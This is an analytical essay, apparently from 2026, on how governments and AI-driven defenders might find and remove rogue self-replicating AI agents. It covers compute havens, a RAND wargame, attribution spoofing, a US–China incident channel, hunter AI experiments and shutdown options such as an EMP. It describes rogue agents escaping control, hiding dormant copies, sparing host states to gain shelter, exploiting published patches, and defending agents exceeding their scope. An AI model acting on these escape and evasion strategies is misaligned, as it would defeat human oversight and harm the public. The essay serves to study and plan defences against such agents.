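Most of the hardware that agents would want is in a few countries. In May 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's database of large AI computing clusters, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries shared the remaining 10 per cent. The database covers only a minority of the world's total. A government also can't protect every machine in its territory, because an American cloud company can close an account in a data centre abroad without asking the local police.

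A small share of compute could still run many agents. The table is based on the January 2026 total of 15 million H100 equivalents and the assumption that each agent needs two.

| Haven's share of the world's AI computing power | H100 equivalents | Copies if agents get 1% of them | Copies if agents get 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 75 | 750 |
| 1% | 150,000 | 750 | 7,500 |
| 15% | 2.25 million | 11,250 | 112,500 |

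A poor or isolated country could therefore shelter hundreds of copies, but probably not hundreds of thousands. China could shelter far more, so its cooperation matters more than that of any other country except the United States. These limits would be higher if capable models could run on household computers, which every country has.

Even a small haven could keep a population going elsewhere, despite defenders there removing copies faster than the copies reproduce. Suppose 750 protected copies each start one new copy abroad every ten days, or 75 a day in total. If copies outside the haven reproduce at a rate of 0.10 a day and defenders remove them at 0.15, the growth model predicts a steady population of 75/(0.15 − 0.10), or 1,500, outside the haven.

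A haven could also shelter dormant copies, and an unfriendly government would have no reason to let foreign inspectors look for them.

### A rehearsal with American officials

Governments have to know that rogue agents are the problem before they can ask one another to remove them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise about this called Robot Insurgency. RAND, an American research organisation, ran the two-hour exercise four times with different players over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

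| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. The players had to recommend a response without knowing who was responsible, and suggest how to prevent another attack.

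The second turn took place a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread through computer systems worldwide, and were now taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown. The players reconsidered their earlier advice and discussed what to do next.

In every run, the players argued about who had done it, because the answer changed what they wanted to do:

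- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also discourage China from moving against Taiwan.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks and stop it spreading.

Smith and colleagues report that the players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The first conflicts most with the other two, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. A government that wrongly blamed China could therefore lose the partner it needed most in the days when the agents were easiest to remove.

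The players also listed steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. Governments could prepare these steps in advance and start them while investigators were still working.

The players also worried that other countries would take advantage of the crisis, and asked for ways to deter them. They wanted a back channel to China set up beforehand so both sides would know whom to call. Many doubted that any response to the rogue AI would work after it had spread so far.

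The exercise is useful evidence of what American advisers would worry about. It is weaker evidence of how the crisis would unfold, because nobody played the Chinese government, whose suspicions would matter just as much. The players also learned the correct answer with certainty after a week. Real investigators might still disagree by then, or might have good evidence that other governments refused to believe.

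### When an attack looks like somebody else's

Investigators often identify an attacker partly by the style of the attack, because hacking groups reuse tools and habits. Public databases list the techniques each group is known for. Experiments in *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) suggest that AI agents could make this kind of evidence less reliable.

In one experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 received the public profiles of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, then attacked two test networks. Each network was protected by another AI agent that had 30 minutes to prepare. All ten attacks on an imitation company network succeeded, while all ten on an imitation military network failed or ended in stalemate. In the successful attacks, 55 to 80 per cent of the agents' techniques matched the profile of the group they were imitating.

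Balassone and colleagues conclude that the imitations could plausibly pass for the real groups, so even an individual could appear to be a state. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the percentages support, because many techniques are common to several groups. The lead authors also work for Alias Robotics, the company whose agent software they tested.

A simple calculation shows why imitation matters. Suppose a known group is as likely as not to be behind an attack, and that its style appears in 90 per cent of its own attacks but only 5 per cent of other people's. An attack in that style is then the group's work with probability

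0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 95%

If imitators raise the 5 per cent figure to 50 per cent, the probability falls to about 64 per cent. These figures are invented, but few governments would want to risk a war on a probability that low.

If a state launched an agent for cyberwarfare and then lost control of it, the agent might keep the tools and habits it started with. Investigators who traced it to that state could wrongly conclude that the state was still directing it, even if the agent wasn't trying to mislead them.

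In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents took over the defender's own management software and used it to control machines, although none of their profiles told them to. A habit shared by agents with different profiles might help investigators recognise an AI, but it would not show whether anyone controlled the AI. That would take other evidence, such as payments, intercepted orders or records from an AI company. American and Chinese investigators would find it much harder to compare records than OpenAI and Hugging Face did.

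### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China took a first step towards the sort of channel that the RAND players wanted. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After a summit in Washington, the two governments announced on 25 and 26 September that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost the same except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

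Before the summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). But the White House did not specify in its document which incidents the two countries' communication channel would cover, who would run it or how it would work.

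Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use the planned channel. Each government would first need a domestic rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. California already has such a rule for large developers, but it would miss an agent started from downloaded weights with no developer watching.

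A Chinese commentary from early October, 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed much the same unresolved issues. It called for the two sides to define a serious loss of control, decide what they would report and how quickly, and agree on what would happen if one of them failed to report. Without an agreed definition, either government could conceal an embarrassing escape and claim that it fell below the threshold.

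The country receiving an alert would also have to believe it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that if agents got into one country's sensitive infrastructure, it was unclear how the other country could show that it was not attacking deliberately. A government might have to share logs or let outsiders examine the model, which could reveal secrets about its technology or its own hacking.

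Little of this was public by mid-November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, but that "our interests will not always coincide". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

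When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The most specific result was an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That agreement might make software less likely to start a war in response to a rogue agent's attack, but it does not help remove the agent.

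The countries were also in a dispute over chips, because China had threatened countermeasures against the new American rule on renting computing power. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes promises of closer cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published operating rules for the channel by the end of the month. The countries had agreed to the channel, but there was no public evidence that it could carry a useful warning in time.

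### Common interest and the temptation to wait

A population of rogue agents that attacked everyone would give every government a reason to remove it. The RAND players assumed this when they turned to China for help. But governments would not all suffer equally, and some might gain from a rival's losses. Roughly, a state benefits from removing the agents on its territory if

h > c + g

where h is the harm it expects them to do at home, c is the cost of removing them, and g is what it gains by leaving them alone, including any advantage from the damage they do to a rival. Suppose h is $1 billion a year, c is $300 million and g is $500 million. The state should remove the agents. If the agents did only $600 million of harm there, it would do better to leave them.

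Rogue agents could make a state more willing to shelter them by not attacking its people. Some Russian ransomware checks a computer's language settings and leaves the machine alone if they suggest that it is in Russia or a neighbouring country. Rogue agents could do the same. Even if none did so deliberately, a government that removed only the agents that harmed its own people would leave the ones that attacked foreigners. The surviving agents would steadily become less of a problem for that country while remaining just as dangerous to others.

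A government that sheltered rogue agents would be taking a large risk, because it would depend on the continued restraint of software that it had not designed and could not recall, and that might switch to a stronger model at any time. Even a program written by a state's own hackers can harm that state. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine, and it spread around the world and hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft.

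States have a stronger common interest in eradicating agents that are destructive and indiscriminate than agents that quietly steal from foreigners and bring the money into the host country. A state that shelters rogue agents would probably keep the second kind. Even a state that wanted them gone might not let a rival search its networks, because a team looking for rogue agents would see much the same things as a team of spies.

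Defenders could avoid some of this distrust by sending information instead of asking for access. The United States could give China the fingerprint of a weights file, the text of the agents' instructions and the addresses the agents had contacted, and Chinese investigators could do the searching. The United States would give up little, and c would be lower for China. The United States could not independently check that the search was thorough, but it could watch whether new copies kept arriving from Chinese addresses.

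## Whether more capable AI could hunt rogue agents down

Defenders searching a country's networks for rogue agents will probably leave much of the work to AI. They can pay for frontier models, while a self-hosted agent usually has to run whatever weights it can download and fit on its hardware. Some people therefore expect defenders to win by using better models to find and repair software flaws before the agents can use them, learn to recognise rogue behaviour, and remove copies faster than the survivors can adapt. An API-dependent agent might use a frontier model too, but the company running that model would be among those hunting it.

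### How far ahead the defenders are

The best open-weight models roughly indicate what a self-hosted agent could run. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that they were four months behind the frontier on average, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Hunting depends more on hacking skill, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, compares GLM-5.2, the model that completed Anthropic's worm test, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out how a program works, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

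Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, put it at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The true gap in general ability may be wider, because *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. An agent running on a gaming computer would be even further behind.

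How much a lead is worth depends on how fast models improve. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a frontier model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a model with a lead of L months can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/4.7)

A six-month lead gives defenders an advantage in ability of a factor of 2.4, and a one-year lead gives 5.9. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months, and at that rate a six-month lead would give a factor of 1.7. Faster progress gives defenders a bigger advantage for the same lead, but no extra time to use it.

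AISI's newest test suggests that one generation of models can determine whether an AI is able to break into a well-defended network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with strong protections and no planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of their target in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours and $168. However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended.

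### Why a lead in months is easily lost

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has had the kind of head start this argument relies on. In one release, it fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Work with the earlier Opus 4.6 had led to 22 such fixes. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) partly credits better ways of steering the models and filtering their reports.

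But publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it turned eight into working attacks without help. It did the same with eight of 21 patches for the core of Windows, although it couldn't see the source code. Open-weight models can do this too. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built one-click attacks for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

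A rogue agent with an older model can therefore wait for defenders to find and fix a flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Defenders may be months ahead until they publish a fix, but afterwards they might have only days to get it installed.

Many owners would take much longer than that. Suppose ten million machines share a flaw, and defenders publish a fix six months before rogue agents could have found the flaw on their own. If half the remaining machines install the fix each week, practically none will be vulnerable after six months. If the number falls only as fast as Conficker infections did in the median country, about 7.9 million will still be vulnerable. Conficker's figures measure infections, not missing patches, but both depend on whether owners look after their machines.

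In *a year to fix security*, jyn argues that frontier models make it possible to find and fix flaws in the time left, and that deploying the fixes is the hard part. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to install fixes within hours, and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't patch or monitor, according to Help Net Security. It expects open-weight models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's during 2027.

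Developers of open-weight models could give defenders more time by delaying a release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security companies evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That might be enough time to update a browser, but not to update the machines in a hospital.

Defenders also won't find every flaw first. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Those models trailed the frontier. A rogue agent running on a weaker model doesn't need to find as many flaws as a stronger model does, because it can spread through a single flaw that everyone else has missed.

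### What a hunt involves

Detection means noticing a machine that might hold an agent. A US Army adviser says in The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* that the Army's AI monitoring platform detects malicious activity roughly 90 per cent of the time. That figure is hard to judge without the number of false alarms. The Army also plans to use decoys to draw attackers away from important systems and make them waste computing power. Decoys should work well against agents that spread by hacking, because these agents have to keep looking for new machines and would sometimes choose a fake one.

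The next step is to confirm which of the suspicious machines hold an agent. If 1,000 of ten million machines do, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one clean machine in a thousand will flag 900 machines that hold an agent and about 10,000 that don't. An analyst who spent two hours on each would need about eleven working years to check them all. AI could examine thousands at once, so it may save the most time at this step. It might still struggle to tell a rogue agent from a lawful one running the same model.

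Removing a rogue agent involves stopping the program, deleting its files, repairing the flaw it came through and changing any passwords it could have read. An AI system could do this in minutes, but organisations are cautious about letting it. Google gives the agents that test its networks only minimal rights, according to IT-Administrator's *KI gegen KI*. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, told the same meeting as the adviser that the Army was still asking "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?"

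Finally, defenders have to watch for the agent's return on cleaned machines and on others with the same weakness. Software can do this continuously and cheaply, but only on networks whose owners have installed it.

### Experiments with defending agents

The most relevant experiments come from Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April. A cyber range is a practice network on which people rehearse attacks. The researchers first let an AI attacker loose on several ranges with nobody defending them, then repeated some of the attacks with AI defenders working at the same time. They tried three arrangements:

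- one defender on a machine that the attacker's traffic was likely to pass through;
- a separate defender on every machine, with no coordination between them;
- one defender with full administrative access to the whole network.

The table compares two models as defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 was a frontier model, while alias2-mini is a smaller model that companies can run on their own hardware. In the first row, the attacker had an hour to capture "flags", which were marker files planted on the target machines.

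| Practice network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two test networks, of 6 and 30 machines | Attacker captured every flag | None, with the best arrangement | Matched Opus 4.6 |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 machines lost | None lost | None lost |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines lost | 45 per cent fewer lost, about three times as slowly | 11 of 13 lost |

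In the most informative case, the company network, the small model noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 and also removed malware that Opus 4.6 had left. But it didn't change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of the system. Quick detection helped little because the removal was incomplete. On the military network, the small model benefited from protections that were already in place.

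These results suggest that active defence makes a large difference and that the better model sometimes matters. They are weaker evidence about hunting, because the defenders knew which machines to protect and could log in to them, whereas hunters would have to find agents long established on strangers' machines. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or for CYBER RANGES, the company that supplied the two larger exercises, so independent tests would be valuable.

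### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Some researchers have considered tools that would spread by themselves to deal with machines that nobody is defending. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, examines two such tools, both speculative, along with the more destructive options of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse and a global internet shutdown. The paper considers these as responses to a rogue AI that has spread worldwide and threatens a catastrophe.

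"Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. They would have to break into machines, keep running there and alter themselves to suit new surroundings. Ideally, they would have a kill switch so people could remove them afterwards. Vermeer doubts that the vermin could adapt faster than a powerful AI could wipe them out, and warns that the AI might find the kill switch and use it.

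Denying rogue agents memory might be easier than denying them processing time. The compressed version of the larger Palisade model needs 61 gigabytes, so it could not start on an 80-gigabyte chip if another program had already filled 25 gigabytes. But the machine's owner would lose that memory too, and the program would not affect dormant copies until something tried to start them.

Hunter/killer AI would spread in the same way, but it would look for the rogue AI on each machine and delete it. It would have to be skilled enough to defeat an opponent that adapts, while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects these requirements might be incompatible, because a hunter that waits for permission could lose to an opponent that acts immediately. But he thinks the hunter would have a large advantage in computing power, since it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to rely on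 hijacked devices. That might make up for the limits people placed on the hunter.

Gruetzemacher puts countermeasure AI in his least disruptive class of response. This is reasonable if the AI runs only on computers whose owners have agreed to it, but an AI that broke into millions of computers would be much more disruptive and would raise the legal problems of removing software without the owner's consent.

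In August 2003, an unknown author released Welchia, a worm that hunted another worm, Blaster. Welchia entered Windows computers through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted it and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but its own traffic overloaded many networks. A hunter AI that could rewrite itself would be harder to test beforehand and harder to recall than Welchia, which was a simple program with a fixed purpose.

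Defenders have to choose between keeping an AI hunter easy to control and letting it reach more computers. A hunter that never copies itself is fairly easy to stop, but it can't get to a neglected computer whose owner has never heard of the hunter. To get there without the owner's help, it would need much the same abilities as a rogue agent.

### When the defenders have no lead

Defenders lose their lead if rogue agents get hold of frontier weights. An agent that escaped from an AI company with an unreleased model would have a better model than most defenders until the company released it. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents ran on the company's own advanced models, while Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face still ended the attack within days, so a defender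 who knows the network can sometimes stop an attack with a weaker model.

Most defenders don't have the best tools. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. This keeps those abilities from criminals, but it also means a small hosting company may have tools no better than the agents have.

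Defenders also have to protect every target, because an attacker can choose the weakest. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues in The Next Web's article that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic of open release replies in the same article that a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital can't. Delangue is probably right about attacks by copies that behave alike, and the critic is probably right about old equipment that nobody can update quickly.

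The hunters might also escape control. Eubank said that none of the Army's agents had yet strayed, but they worked under tight limits. Some agents in the experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues went beyond their assigned scope. A hunter would hold passwords for many networks and have permission to delete software, so a rogue agent that captured or deceived it would gain a great deal. If both ran on the same model, a trick that worked on one might work on the other.

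### Whether well-behaved AI can match every move

A broader argument applies even if the defenders' AI is no more capable than the rogue agents. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered whether people with well-behaved AI could copy anything that an equally capable AI with bad aims did to gain influence. If they could, and they started with 99 per cent of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player in certain games can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it instead.

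Applied to rogue agents, the argument means that lawful companies can enter any business in which the agents make money, and defenders can search for flaws using any method the agents discover. Even if the argument is entirely right, this would stop the population from taking over but wouldn't eradicate it. If defenders and lawful users kept 99.9 per cent of the world's computing power, the rest could still run thousands of copies of the larger Palisade model.

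Critics doubt this assumption. A rogue agent benefits from hiding, but defenders gain nothing by doing the same. They also can't lawfully steal computing power or defraud people to keep pace with agents that do. An agent that doesn't care what survives can also do damage that defenders have no reason to copy. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that people might refuse to carry out an effective defence recommended by their AI because it would be illegal or politically unacceptable. Christiano himself discussed many ways the assumption could fail.

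An alternative is to make the world harder to attack, so that defenders don't have to counter each move. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that success would protect against hostile governments and criminals as well as rogue AI, whatever model they used. But two general-purpose models got through the defences of Zero Energy, a hardened network.

### Which side gains as both improve

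Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between attack and defense in contests where AI agents do both at the same time. Fixed protections seem to become less effective as attackers improve, since Astra broke into a network that the previous model had failed to breach. That network had automated protection on its machines but no person or AI responding to the attack. The *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* results suggest that an active AI defender could make up for some of this lost protection, though nobody appears to have tested one against an attacker as strong as Astra.

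The Firefox figures don't show whether stronger models will eventually run out of serious flaws to find. If a program has a limited number of them, a strong enough model could find nearly all of them before release, leaving little for later attackers to find. But Mythos Preview found many flaws after Opus 4.6 had already searched, so the next model might find many more. Mozilla could test this by running each new model on the same version of the browser and seeing whether the number of new flaws falls towards zero.

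Improving AI will probably favour defenders in the long run on machines that somebody maintains. Defenders can examine software before releasing it, install fixes automatically and monitor their machines around the clock, and they have far more computing power. The next year or two could be worse for them, while organisations are still learning to install fixes within hours and open-weight models are catching up with Astra. On neglected machines, every improvement in AI helps the attacker, because nobody is there to use the better defences.

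AI hunters would reduce a large population of rogue agents faster than people could alone, but most of the agents left would probably be on neglected machines or on networks whose owners or governments had refused to let the hunters in.

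## Whether drastic measures would work and be tolerated

To attack the agents that AI hunters missed, governments could still shut down the things those agents depend on, but people depend on the same things. The table lists the main options from least to most destructive. Most of its figures are rough estimates.

| Measure | Likely cost | Agents it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Closing one data centre | $3–5 million a day in lost rent, for 50,000 H100s | Those running anywhere else |
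| Closing cloud regions | Large but hard to estimate | Those in other regions or on private machines |
| Cutting a country's internet connections | $100–120 million a day in Iran; perhaps $8–10 billion in the United States | Those abroad, and those inside that don't need a foreign connection |
| Shutting down the internet worldwide | Perhaps more than $30 billion a day | Most self-hosted agents, though they would spread more slowly |
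| Nuclear electromagnetic pulse | Long power failures and possibly nuclear war | Those on shielded or unplugged machines |

### Data centres and cloud regions

In an appendix on emergency shutdowns, Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to shut down agents that run only in data centres. Investigators would first have to find the right buildings, for example from the agents' internet addresses. Data centres have batteries and generators, so cutting the mains supply might not be enough, and investigators would usually need the operator's help. Staff should disconnect the network before the power, because switching a machine off erases its working memory, which might contain clues to where other copies are.

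A data centre that rents out 50,000 H100s at $2.50 to $4 each an hour earns $3 million to $4.8 million a day. Closing it for a few days would therefore be cheap compared with the other options, although its customers would also lose work.

A cloud region is a group of data centres that a company runs as a unit, and many businesses keep everything in one region. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's Northern Virginia region disrupted banks, games and messaging services in several countries for about 15 hours. A government that closed a region would cause similar disruption for as long as the closure lasted.

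Gruetzemacher doubts that an emergency would often call for closing just two or three data centres. If closing one isn't enough, the agents have probably spread to many, and the response would have to be much broader. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise also doubted that a targeted shutdown would be possible by that stage.

### Cutting off a country

Iran's government blocked nearly all access to the global internet in a large, well-connected country from 28 February to 26 May 2026, during a war with the United States and Israel (Digital Impact Lab, 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*). For almost all of the first 52 days, traffic across the border was below 1 per cent of its earlier level.

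RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians* reports an estimate by Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce that the internet shutdown caused direct losses of $30 million to $40 million a day and indirect losses of $70 million to $80 million. Over 88 days, that would come to $8.8 billion to $10.6 billion. Kolahi's members wanted the shutdown to end, but the telecommunications minister's figure of $35 million a day for the core of the digital economy was similar to Kolahi's estimate of direct losses. The war and an American blockade were hurting the same businesses, so it is hard to say how much of the damage the shutdown caused.

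Iran's economy produces very roughly $1 billion a day, so these losses would be 10 to 12 per cent of its output. The same share of American output would be $8 billion to $10 billion a day. A complete shutdown would probably cost more, because Iran kept a domestic network running and let some institutions stay online.

Estimates of financial loss also leave out much of the harm. Mint's *The longest internet blackout in history Is crippling Iran’s economy* (2026) describes people who couldn't get their medical records or tell relatives where they were. About 10 million jobs depended directly or indirectly on the digital economy.

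The Iranian method would work poorly against rogue agents. Copies inside the country could have reached one another over the domestic network. The government also kept a list of approved users and sold businesses and academics a service called Internet Pro, which gave them the same access as before. An agent that broke into an approved company's computer could have used its connection. A shorter list would give agents fewer ways out, but a spokesman for Iranian trade guilds pointed out that an online shop's access is useless if its customers have none.

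Satellite connections make it even harder to cut a country off from the internet. In September, Iran's deputy communications minister said that if Starlink spread widely, the government would have to cut the electricity in a crisis because it could no longer cut the internet. As satellite links become common, other governments might also have to shut off the power to take their countries offline.

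### Shutting down the internet

In November 2025, Vermeer analysed for RAND whether the United States could shut down the global internet at short notice, and considered three ways to do it.

One way to shut down the internet is to attack routing. The internet consists of many separate networks, which use the border gateway protocol (BGP) to share which addresses they can reach. A few very large networks, known as Tier 1 providers, connect most of the others. If they all withdrew their routes at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. However, the US government would need to control nearly all of these providers at the same time, and most are probably outside the United States. Monitoring systems might also detect the change and reverse it automatically, and smaller networks could set up other routes.

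Defenders might instead target a security system that uses digital certificates to check routes. Five regional registries run its top level, so defenders would have fewer organisations to control. But networks that don't use the system ignore cancelled certificates, and few networks use it. In a 2022 survey of network operators interested in routing security, only 15 per cent had reviewed or tested it.

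The second way is to attack the domain name system (DNS), which turns domain names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level consists of 13 root servers, which 12 organisations run on nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this approach might be easier than controlling the Tier 1 providers. Other servers hold copies of the root information, so names would keep working for a while, but he expects most lookups to fail after about a day. An agent could avoid the problem by storing the numerical addresses it needed, which people rarely do.

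The third way is to disconnect the physical links. Undersea cables carry more than 99 per cent of internet traffic between continents, and exchange points are buildings where networks connect. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 600 active or planned cables and over 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private connections between large companies. Vermeer concludes that a complete physical shutdown in time to stop a rogue AI would be impossible.

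A partial shutdown could still slow the agents' spread. If only a 1-megabit-per-second connection were left between two countries, the 119-gigabyte model from the Palisade test would take 11 days to cross it, while a 100-kilobyte file of instructions would take less than a second. Self-hosted agents would struggle to send whole copies abroad but could still exchange plans. They could also keep running, whereas API-dependent agents would stop if they lost contact with their model's provider.

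The cost would be more than $30 billion a day if the world lost the same share of its output as Iran. By comparison, Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* estimates that 212 government-imposed outages in 28 countries cost $19.7 billion over the whole year. That figure comes from a model, not a direct count of losses, and it includes blocks on social media. Top10VPN also reviews services that people use to get round such blocks.

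### Disabling computers with software

Barnett and colleagues aren't sure it is technically possible to shut down agents that have spread widely across personal computers. They suggest research into several last resorts, including "pervasive cyber weapons", which could disable machines in many places at once.

An accident in July 2024 gave some idea of what such a weapon might do. A faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers in the world. The failure grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. Parametrix, which analyses outage risk for insurers, estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft.

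CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often needed someone to repair them by hand. Most were working again after about a week and a half. Recovery was this quick because CrowdStrike's customers mostly had technical staff and everyone knew which file to delete. A rogue agent's files might differ between machines, and many home users would have nobody to help them.

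The accident affected only computers with CrowdStrike's software, and a deliberate attack would also need a way into each machine. Neglected computers that no security company manages would be harder to reach.

### Nuclear electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth releases gamma rays, which knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, which makes them give off a very short, powerful burst of radio energy. This electromagnetic pulse can create high voltages in wires on the ground. A slower part of the pulse can send damaging currents through long power lines.

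The fast part can reach 50,000 volts per metre. A conductor one centimetre long could then pick up

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

An electromagnetic pulse that induces around 500 volts in a short conductor could destroy small electronic parts, and longer cables would pick up more energy. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, which would leave around 50 volts in the same conductor. Concrete and masonry give less protection, but many devices have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer therefore thinks nobody can predict the damage inside real buildings without setting off a pulse. Large data centres, which might be the main targets, could offer good protection.

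The number of explosions needed is also a problem. A burst below about 100 kilometres can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field is above 75 per cent of its peak over only about 100,000 of them. From this, Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States at high strength. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions couldn't all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between pulses, and Vermeer doesn't know how long that takes.

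Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the launches for the start of a nuclear war. The United States might try to warn them beforehand, but they would have to believe that it was about to wreck their infrastructure for their own benefit. The US–China incident channel was far from ready to carry such a warning.

Even a successful electromagnetic pulse might harm people more than it harms the agents. Power grids have very long wires, so they are easier to damage than a computer in a shielded building. Defenders would also need electricity and communications to deal with whatever survived. A memory stick in a drawer has almost no wiring to pick up the pulse, so dormant copies might survive better than hospitals and water pumps. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option, and he thinks authorities who knew where an AI was running would do better to cut that area's power.

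### How much time a shutdown buys

None of these measures reliably destroys dormant copies, which could restart the population afterwards, so a shutdown mostly buys time.

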